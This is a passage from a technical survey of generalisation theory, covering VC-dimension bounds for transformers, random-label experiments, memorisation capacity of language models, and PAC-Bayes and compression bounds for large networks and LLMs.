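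The upper bound comes from the same region count. The signs of the differences between scores determine which position hard attention selects. Comparing the scores of every pair of positions, for each position that attends to them, takes about T³ polynomials per attention head and example. In Warren's theorem, the number of polynomials enters the exponent only through its logarithm, so T³ adds only a multiple of log T to each exponent.

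The proof of the lower bound uses the input as a lookup table. With T = 1,025, the sequence has room for all 1,024 possible strings of ten labels. A single lookup selects one of these strings and so determines ten labels. Repeating this across layers and groups of parameters gives the product of L, W and log T.

These results assume exact real arithmetic, ReLU units between the attention layers, and a positional encoding (the numbers that represent each token's position) that training doesn't change. They leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside most real transformers. Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to transformers that write T′ intermediate tokens before the answer. If some transformer in the class fits the truth exactly and the training data include the intermediate tokens, about LW log((T + T′)W)/ε examples are enough for a learner that fits every example.

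Warren's theorem applies to polynomials, so it doesn't cover the exponentials in softmax attention. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use a theorem of Khovanskii's, which limits the number of separate pieces in a set defined by polynomials and exponentials together. The logarithm of this limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention uses one exponential for each pair of positions, or about T² for an input of T positions, so the logarithm grows as about T⁴. A method that Karpinski and Macintyre developed in the 1990s for networks with S-shaped activations then gives a VC dimension of at most order T⁴ for a transformer of fixed size. This result allows layer normalisation and unrestricted weights.

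The true order may be much lower. The best lower bound Dooley and colleagues give is of order T, and it relies on changing the positional encoding between functions. Yang and colleagues keep the encoding fixed, so comparing log T with T doesn't measure the effect of softmax alone.

Even so, the T⁴ limit implies that a transformer of fixed size cannot compute some rules that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in a sequence, even if we choose new parameters for every sequence length. A sequence of length T has C(T + 5, 5) possible sets of counts, and these rules can label them in every way, so the class has a VC dimension of order T⁵. For long enough sequences, this exceeds the limit for a transformer of fixed size.

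### Which networks have a finite dimension?

The region count depends on the activation function, but nearly all standard architectures have finite dimension. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* proves this with a single argument based on o-minimality, an idea from mathematical logic.

We start with the sets defined by polynomial inequalities and add the graphs of other functions, such as the exponential. We then include every set we can build from these using unions, complements, products and projections. The resulting collection is o-minimal if each of its sets on the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. This holds when we add the exponential function but not when we add the sine, because sin x = 0 at infinitely many isolated points.

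The case of one parameter θ shows why this makes the VC dimension finite. For each input, the values of θ that give label 1 form a finite union of intervals. By a basic theorem about o-minimal structures, there is an N such that every input needs at most N intervals. With m inputs, the line of parameter values has at most 2Nm endpoints, and the labelling can change only at these points. The class therefore produces at most 4Nm + 1 labellings, which is less than 2^m once m is large. The sine rules have no such N, because sin(ωx) changes sign infinitely often as ω grows.

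The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, the smooth activations in current language models, softmax attention, layer normalisation and pooling. The weights can be arbitrarily large, but the architecture and input length must be fixed. A recurrent network, which applies the same step repeatedly, is therefore covered only if the number of steps is limited. The proof gives no usable value for the dimension.

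Sine and cosine are the main exceptions. They cause no trouble in a positional encoding with fixed frequencies and a limited number of positions, but a trainable frequency with no upper limit lets the network reproduce the sine rules.

An S-shaped activation doesn't guarantee a finite pseudo-dimension either. Achour and colleagues mention a pathological one that lets networks of a fixed size, with two hidden layers, approximate smooth functions as closely as we like. By their theorem, a class with finite pseudo-dimension can't do this, so those networks must have infinite pseudo-dimension.

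### How hard is it to compute the VC dimension?

If a class is finite, we can list it in a table with a row for each rule and a column for each input, and a computer can search for the largest shattered set. Let N be the number of rows plus the number of columns. The VC dimension d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so the computer only needs to check sets of up to log₂ N inputs. This takes time of order N^(constant × log N), which grows faster than any fixed power of N but far more slowly than 2^N. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 inputs, d is at most 9, and there are about 2.7 × 10^21 sets of nine inputs to check.

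*The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on faster methods, including Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's proof that computing the VC-dimension of a class given as a table is LogNP-complete. LogNP lies between P (problems solvable in polynomial time) and NP (problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time). A polynomial-time algorithm therefore exists only if LogNP equals P, which most experts doubt. The problem is even harder when the class is given as a short program instead of a table.

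Particular classes may still have exact formulas. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) points out that the hardness results concern arbitrary tables and do not apply to structured families such as intervals.

More precise statements about the running time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be made true. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant, which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate algorithm.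 Both algorithms have machine-checked proofs.

The refutation also disproves two stronger hypotheses, randomised ETH and Gap-ETH. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) used randomised ETH, and *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (2022) used Gap-ETH.

| Result about the VC dimension of a listed class | Assumption | Status since October 2026 |
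|---|---|---|
| The problem is LogNP-complete | none | stands |
| No algorithm is substantially faster than N^(constant × log N) | ETH | unsupported in this form |
| With v inputs, no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than v | ETH | unsupported |
| Even approximation to within a factor of about 2 takes nearly quasi-polynomial time | randomised ETH | unsupported |
| No polynomial-time approximation has a factor growing more slowly than log N | Gap-ETH, or separately a hypothesis about hidden cliques in random graphs | rests on the clique hypothesis alone |

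"Unsupported" does not mean false. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT faster, but that alone doesn't give a faster way to compute the VC dimension.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is consistent with the new algorithms. It implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The paper doesn't discuss the VC dimension, but a slightly weaker form of the result in the table's second row still holds under this hypothesis.

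Foucaud and colleagues encode the question of whether a graph can be coloured with three colours as a table. They split the graph's n vertices into groups and make each valid colouring of a group an input. They choose the rules so that the VC dimension reaches the number of groups exactly when colourings of the groups can be combined into a valid colouring of the whole graph. With about √n groups of √n vertices, log N is only of order √n. An algorithm that computed the VC dimension in time N^((log N)^0.9) would then decide three-colourability in time 2^(constant × n^0.95), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. The same argument works for any fixed power below 1 in place of 0.9.

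## Why do these bounds fail to explain large neural networks?

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. One of the simplest takes 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers, as input. It has three layers of 512 ReLU units each, followed by ten outputs, and it chooses the category with the highest output. It has 1,735,178 parameters, about 35 for every training picture.

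The growth function applies to yes-or-no rules, so suppose we ask only whether the network's answer is one of the first five categories. The region count that Bartlett and colleagues use gives a VC dimension of at most 108 million for this class. With zero training error, the Rademacher form of the bound falls below 1 at about 5.4 examples per unit of VC dimension. That requires about 580 million pictures, nearly 12,000 times as many as the data set contains.

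The figure of 108 million is only an upper limit, so the true VC dimension could be far lower. It would have to be below about 9,300 for 50,000 pictures to be enough. An experiment with random labels makes that very unlikely.

### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues gave every training picture a random category label and retrained the same networks with the same settings. No rule can correctly predict such labels on new pictures more than 10% of the time. The table shows the results without regularisation (techniques meant to prevent overfitting). The Inception and AlexNet networks are small versions of well-known image networks.

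| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

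Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels. As the experimenters randomised a larger share of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

Regularisation made less difference than many researchers expected. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and a penalty on large weights together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing all regularisation lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With two regularisers, the larger ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. AlexNet with the weight penalty was the one exception, failing to fit random labels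 on CIFAR-10.

### A small network that fits any sample

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2m + n weights can fit any targets on any m different inputs of n numbers each. For CIFAR-10 this means 102,352 weights, about a seventeenth as many as the three-layer network has.

We first choose a direction along which the m inputs have different positions, and replace each input by its position. This takes n weights. We then use one ReLU unit per input, and each unit switches on just before its own input. The first input therefore activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so we can set the m output weights one at a time.

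Suppose the positions are 1, 2 and 3, the units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. At position 1 the first unit outputs 0.5, so its weight must be 2. At position 2 the first unit contributes 3, and the second outputs 0.5, so a weight of −6 brings the sum to 0. At position 3 the first two units contribute 5 and −9, so the third needs a weight of 10.

Because the targets can be any real numbers, the pseudo-dimension of this class is also at least m, and so is its fat-shattering dimension at every gap.

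### What the random labels prove

Fitting one random labelling comes close to proving that a class shatters the sample. For our yes-or-no question, the random categories amount to fair coin tosses, so the chance of a perfect fit is at most the share of the 2^50,000 labellings that the class can produce. If that share were below 5%, the chance of the perfect fit would also have been below 5%.

The Sauer-Shelah lemma implies that a class that produces at least 5% of the labellings has a VC dimension of at least about 24,800. Its Rademacher complexity on these pictures is at least 0.989, because McDiarmid's inequality limits how much the quality of the best fit can vary between random labellings. So, with 95% confidence, the bound for the three-layer network would be vacuous even if we knew its VC dimension exactly.

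Any bound that depends only on the class, the sample size and δ allows the same gap between risk and training error for true and random labels. Inception's risk exceeded its training error by about 0.90 on random labels, so a valid bound has to allow roughly that much. It must then allow as much on the true labels, where the gap was only 0.14. Measuring the Rademacher complexity on the actual pictures doesn't help, since both runs use the same pictures. A bound can give different values for the two runs only if it uses the labels or the rule that training found.

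### How much do language models memorise?

The random-label runs don't show how much more the networks could have memorised. A random choice among ten categories carries about 3.3 bits of information, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per parameter for the three-layer network.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage limit of small GPT-style transformers. They trained the models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried 704 bits and there was no pattern to learn. They then calculated how many bits a trained model's predictions would save in storing the data. As the data set grew, this number rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

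The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The constructions that prove lower bounds on the VC dimension pack many labels into the digits of a single weight, but ordinary training seems to make little use of the extra digits.

The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the task and the training. Song and Ye found about 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026). Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits for invented biographical facts that the model saw 1,000 times, and 1 bit for facts it saw 100 times. All these figures are lower limits, because a network trained with a better method might store more.

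Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They tuned the training settings for each model and allowed up to 40,000 passes over the data. Between 45 and 49,920 random facts, the width a transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N. The number of parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token, therefore grew like (log N)². But the vocabulary also grew with N, which enlarged the embedding table. When N is large, roughly (log N)² parameters of fixed precision can't hold N independent facts, so the table must store most of the information.

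Large language models are usually trained on far more data than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. Such models can still reproduce some training passages word for word, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorise a sentence after fewer presentations.

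Capacity alone doesn't determine whether a model memorises its training data or learns a general rule. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number, and compared how long the models took to learn the rule with how long they took to memorise the same number of random labels. Some of the smaller models could have memorised the training set but learned the general rule straight away, apparently because that was faster. According to the curve Song and Ye fitted, memorising took about 37 passes over the data when the labels filled a tenth of a model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they filled half.

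### Restricting the class to what training reaches

This suggests applying uniform convergence only to the rules that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even this can fail, using the linear rule mentioned in the first section.

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The first part of each input is 2y**u**, where **u** is a fixed vector of squared length 1/m, so this part reveals the label. The second part is a noise vector of D random numbers whose squares sum to about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example. The weights become 2m**u** on the first part and, on the second, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The rule outputs the sign of the weighted sum.

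With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the two parts contribute these amounts to the sum:

| Input | First part | Noise part |
|---|---|---|
| A new example | 4y | random, typically about 1 in size |
| A training example | 4y | 32y, give or take about 1 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4y | −32y, give or take about 1 |

The rule therefore gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong, but every example in the reversed sample.

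A uniform guarantee may exclude a share δ of all samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every rule. If δ is at most 1/4, then with probability at least 1/2 a random sample and its reversal both remain. So even if we keep only rules with risk close to zero, some rule is wrong on every point of a remaining sample, and the gap between its risk and its error on that sample is almost 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although they too formed a typical sample.

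Some published bounds replace the parameter count with measures of the size of the weights. In one test of these bounds, five-layer networks were trained on m images of handwritten digits, with the weights updated after each image. The test error fell roughly like m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error to less than a third and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

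Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge an important limit of their theorem, which is that it covers only two-sided bounds. The theorem relies on a rule with low risk having high error on the reversed sample, whereas a generalisation bound only has to rule out low sample error for a rule with high risk. In the linear example, every remaining rule has low risk, so no rule's sample error can be far below its risk. But we can use this fact only if we already know that the risks are low, which is what we wanted to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both directions and are difficult to make one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation.

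### Bounding a nearby rule instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer that we can apply uniform convergence to a different rule, close to the learned one. Call the learned rule h and the surrogate q, and write "gap" for risk minus training error. Then

gap of h = (risk of h − risk of q) + (gap of q) + (training error of q − training error of h).

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The surrogate may fit the sample less well than h, as long as the other two terms are manageable.

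In one example, each input is a string of, say, 40 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are ones. The learned rule is wrong only on inputs outside the sample that reverse every bit of a training input. With 1,000 training examples, it errs on at most 1,000 of about a trillion possible inputs. But, ignoring ties, reversing every bit in the sample gives an equally probable sample on which the rule is almost always wrong.

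The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of each training input and draws new random ones for every prediction. It errs on the opposite of a given training input only if the new bits match the discarded ones, a chance of about one in a million. On average, its risk is the same as the original rule's. The resulting bound on the original rule's expected gap is about 0.7%, whereas applying uniform convergence directly gives a bound near 100%.

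The surrogate must retain enough information about the sample. If it retains none, the surrogate class has only one member, uniform convergence holds trivially, and the equation just restates the gap we wanted to bound. Negrea and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to separate the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part that needs another argument. These examples don't show how to find a useful surrogate for a real network.

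### Benign overfitting

Another example is linear regression with more input coordinates than examples. Infinitely many choices of weights then fit the sample exactly, and the standard method picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares. If the labels contain noise, this rule fits the noise too. Yet Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler proved in 2019 that its risk under squared error can approach the variance of the noise, the lowest risk any rule can have. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

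To fit noisy labels and still predict well, a rule needs inputs that vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others. Suppose we have 1,000 examples, one direction with variance 1, and a million directions with variance one millionth each. The rule can use the million small directions to fit the noise in the labels. A new example's components in those directions are almost perpendicular to those of the training examples, so the fitted noise hardly affects the rule's prediction. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear rule tolerates noise for the same reason.

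The theorem bounds the extra risk from fitted noise by a constant times the noise variance times

(large directions / examples) + (examples / small directions).

In this example, the sum is 1/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.002. Directions count fully in the second term only if their variances are equal, and the total variance must also be small compared with the number of examples. With only 1,000 low-variance directions, the second term would be 1, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a small extra risk.

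Uniform convergence can't explain this result directly, because the learned rule's training error is zero while its risk is at least the noise variance. Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the rule that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. The gap between the surrogate's risk and its training error tends to zero uniformly under the same conditions that make overfitting benign. (They originally claimed this under weaker conditions and later corrected the error.) The surrogate's training error accounts for the noise variance, and the argument of Bartlett and his co-authors shows that the difference between the learned rule's risk and the surrogate's tends to zero.

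### Does the theory need replacing?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers had yet to find a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. They kept that position in a 2021 version, which added "still" to the title. Nagarajan and Kolter call for methods beyond uniform convergence. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, attributes the failure of worst-case counting to its leaving out the structure of the data, the path of the optimisation and the particular solution that training reaches.

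Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to fill this gap by measuring the complexity of each trained network separately. The measure depends on how many directions the network's internal features actually use, and in their experiments it fell as networks grew larger. However, computing the bound from the training data alone requires a condition that nobody has yet derived from basic properties of the features.

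In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that learning theory already had the right tools to explain large neural networks. He shows that a polynomial of degree 150 behaves much like these networks if the penalty on its coefficients rises with the degree. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. In his view, a very flexible class is safe to use if the learning method favors simple rules within that class.

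PAC-Bayes and compression bounds penalise a rule less if it is more likely or simpler by a standard fixed in advance. They can therefore give different bounds for the two runs of the random-label experiment. A network that has memorised 166,000 bits of random labels can't have a description much shorter than 166,000 bits, but a network trained on true labels may.

Wilson agrees with the other side that the measures in this report, including the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the fat-shattering dimension, do not explain why these networks generalise. Their methods also overlap, since Li and Xu present their bound as a stronger form of PAC-Bayes. The two sides disagree about how much the older tools explain.

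Wilson is right that a vacuous VC bound is no evidence against learning theory as a whole. But Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples, even though the learned rules predict well. A bound with a low penalty for simple rules also doesn't explain why training finds such rules. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased toward more compressible solutions. One possibility he mentions is that these solutions take up a larger share of the parameter space.

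It is also unclear how to measure simplicity. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear method that picks the smallest possible weights, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390, so the more accurate rule was more complex by that measure.

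## Which bounds say something about large networks?

The random-label experiments do not rule out bounds that depend on the rule that training found. Zhao describes margin and PAC-Bayes bounds as attempts to measure the particular predictor and not only the architecture. The simplest bound of this kind comes from changing one step in the proof for finite classes.

### A penalty for long descriptions

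The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the rules. Structural risk minimisation divides it among classes by weights fixed in advance, and we can do the same for single rules. Each rule h gets a weight P(h) and a failure probability of P(h)δ. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of h exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ gives each rule its own margin. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

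risk ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give this proof and take the weights from the length of each rule's description. Suppose we write every rule as a string of zeros and ones, in a code where no complete description is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the tosses match a given description of b bits with probability 2^(−b), and they can match at most one description. The weights 2^(−b) therefore add up to at most 1. Since ln(1/P(h)) is then b ln 2, the penalty becomes

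√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

With zero training error, the Occam bound falls below 1 when the rule can be described in fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

The three-layer network from the random-label experiments has 1,735,178 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take 55.5 million bits, and the penalty is 19.6. Suppose instead that we generate the starting weights from a fixed random seed and let training move them only along 2,000 directions determined by the same seed. Anyone with the seed can rebuild the network from 2,000 coordinates. At 4 bits per coordinate, the description takes 8,000 bits, and the penalty at δ = 0.05 is 0.24. If this network got 10% of the training pictures wrong on a yes-or-no question, its risk would be at most 34%, compared with 50% for guessing. The VC bound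 for the same architecture falls below 1 only at about 580 million pictures.

For a network that has memorised the random labels, the 166,000 bits in the labels alone give a penalty of 1.07.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound is wasteful when many slightly different networks work equally well, because it still requires an exact description of one of them. A PAC-Bayes bound covers a randomised rule, which draws a new rule from a distribution Q for every prediction. We fix one distribution over rules, the prior P, before seeing the data. Q, the posterior, may depend on the data in any way and need not come from Bayes' theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

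risk of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

The risk and training error of Q are averages over rules drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same distribution of rules. If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the Occam bound. If Q is the prior restricted to a set of rules with 1% of the prior weight, the divergence is only ln 100 ≈ 4.6, even if each rule in the set would take millions of bits to describe.

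Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training has set the weight to 0.5. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.01, a posterior with standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.23 to the divergence. If the network still works with a standard deviation of 1, the weight adds only 0.125.

Dziugaite and Roy used this saving in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, which gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. Langford and Caruana had earlier applied the method to networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy started from a network trained in the usual way, put a normal distribution around each weight, and adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. On a two-category version of the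 MNIST digits, they bounded the error of the randomised networks at 16% to 22%, but this guarantee does not cover the original networks, which lack the added noise.

### Margins and the size of the weights

An older approach uses the fat-shattering dimension. Suppose a linear rule outputs the weighted sum w·x, where the vector of weights has length at most B and every input has length at most R. If the class shatters d inputs at gap γ, then for any choice of signs s₁, …, s_d, one rule produces the corresponding pattern and another produces the opposite pattern. Call their weight vectors u and v. At each input, their outputs lie on opposite sides of the threshold and differ by at least γ, so

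(u − v)·(s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d) ≥ dγ.

The vector u − v has length at most 2B. For some choice of signs, the sum of the inputs has length at most R√d, because its squared length averages at most dR² over random signs. Hence dγ ≤ 2BR√d, which gives

d ≤ (2BR/γ)².

The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. With B = 10, R = 1 and γ = 1, the class shatters at most 400 points at that gap, even if each rule has a million weights.

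To classify, we take the sign of the output. An example's margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. For these linear rules, and for a γ fixed in advance, the Rademacher argument gives

risk ≤ share of the sample with margin below γ + 2BR/(γ√m) + √( ln(1/δ)/2m ).

With 10,000 examples and the same B, R and γ, the last two terms add up to 0.21 at δ = 0.05.

In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved bounds of this type for networks with S-shaped units, using their margins on the sample and their fat-shattering dimension. He bounded that dimension using only the size of the weights and the depth. But many later bounds for deep networks multiply the sizes of the layers' weights, and if each of ten layers can double the length of its input, the product is 1,024.

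In practice these bounds are extremely loose. Dziugaite and Roy found that the best bounds available in 2017 were vacuous for normally trained networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a more recent bound for a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, and got an upper limit of 3.8 × 10^21 percent on its error rate. They attribute such results to the usual training loss, which rewards ever larger weights.

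### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss varies by at most about 18.8 bits.

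Tokens in the same text also depend on one another, so in a 2023 paper Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example. This left few examples and required severe compression. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in a small random subspace, much as in the CIFAR-10 example above, and got a non-vacuous bound. But the compressed model wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on new documents was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained model, whose bound was a vacuous 70.76.

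*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example. It bounds the average loss the model would have if each next token were redrawn with the preceding text held fixed. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sequences where each token can depend on earlier ones, gives the same form of penalty.

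This allows much milder compression. LLaMA2-7B has about 7 billion weights, which take about 14 billion bits at two bits each. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the Occam penalty for the error rate is about 6.4 percentage points. The model's top guess is wrong at most 47.5% of the time according to the published bound, so most of that bound is training error. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives a penalty of 20 points. Its published bound is higher, at 58.3%, although the larger model fits the text better.

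Simple word statistics can't account for these results. Lotfi and colleagues applied the same method to Markov chains, which predict each token from the last few, and got no bound below 10.5 bits. The bound for a quantised GPT-2, whose weights are rounded to a few bits each, was 7.6 bits. However, the guarantee covers only contexts that occur in the data, and users mostly supply new ones.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tighten the token-level bound with an inequality that accounts for the variation of the loss. The main term of the penalty is now proportional to C instead of √C, where C is the description length per token in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In their illustration, the model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits, so C is about 1/9. With a vocabulary of 50,000,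 the gap is then at most about 1.8 nats. On the Pythia models, the bound improved as the models grew. The bound applies to a smoothed and quantised version of each model.

### Bounds that leave the network unchanged

Another way to get a short description is to keep the network fixed and describe only what the new data changed. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, apply PAC-Bayes to prompts that ask Gemini 2.0 Flash whether online comments contain hate speech. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text after a short introduction to the task, so natural wording gets a small penalty. The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?". A long prompt optimised only for accuracy had a vacuous bound of 1.63, although its test error was 14%.

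*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models using only comparisons. An algorithm proposes a change to the weights, and the data determine only whether the new model does better than the best one so far. After b such comparisons there are at most 2^b possible final models, no matter how many weights changed. With 100 comparisons on 8,000 examples, the final model's error rate is within 6.8 percentage points of its training error, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the model people would use, provided the starting model doesn't depend on those 8,000 examples.

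Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They leave the language model unchanged and count the possible sets of allowed features. For Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, they allow 16,001 of 16,384 features, and the count adds 6.5 bits to the bound.

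Most of those 6.5 bits come from a loose formula. Choosing which 16,001 features to keep is the same as choosing which 383 to leave out, and counting the choices that way reduces the term to about 2.2 bits. But the model uses 98% of the dictionary, so the number of features it uses is weak evidence that its internal vocabulary is compact.

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified image network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. The network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and measuring disagreement requires no labels. With a compressed surrogate, they bound the surrogate's error at 20.2%, and adding the disagreement gives a bound of 35.1% for the original network. The compressed part takes only about 0.03 kilobytes because they had already trained the rest of the surrogate on half of the training set, and the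 bound uses only the other half.

The table compares the bounds with guessing and with measured performance.

| Source | What the bound covers | Loss | Guessing | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Digit networks with randomised weights | error rate | 50% | 16–22% | at most about 3%, from held-out data |
| Lotfi and colleagues, by document | GPT-2 trained in compressed form, smoothed | bits per token | 15.62 | 12.12 | 10.53 |
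| Lotfi and colleagues, by token | LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight | error rate of top guess | 99.99% | 47.5% | about 41% on the sample, if the penalty is 6.4 points |
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical quantised, smoothed model | nats per token | 11 | about 3.8 | about 2 in training |
| Madras and colleagues | Prompt for an unchanged model | error rate | 50% | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B with smoothed predictions | bits per token | 17.97 | 13.60 | 6.43 with the sparse features |
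| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet18 | error rate | 90% | 17.4–35.1% with the three best surrogates | 5.84% |

### Would a held-out test do better?

If labelled data are available, testing the finished network on fresh examples usually gives a tighter guarantee. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels and found the same error of 5.84%, Hoeffding's inequality would have bounded the risk at 7.4% with 99% confidence. Their tightest bound, 17.4%, also relies on a held-out test, because they trained that surrogate on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest.

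The other cases are similar. If the hate-speech prompt had an error of 11.2% on 160 fresh comments, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its risk at about 20% with 90% confidence, compared with the bound of 46.8%. For Gemma-2B, applying the inequality directly to the 70,000 test sequences gives a bound of about 7 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede this point but reply that a direct test treats the model as a black box, while their bound separates the contributions of prediction error, reconstruction error and complexity. Bazinet and colleagues reply that unlabelled data are much cheaper than labelled data. A bound can also guide training, as in the work of Dziugaite and Roy and of Madras and colleagues, whereas a test set loses its independence once a learner optimises against it.

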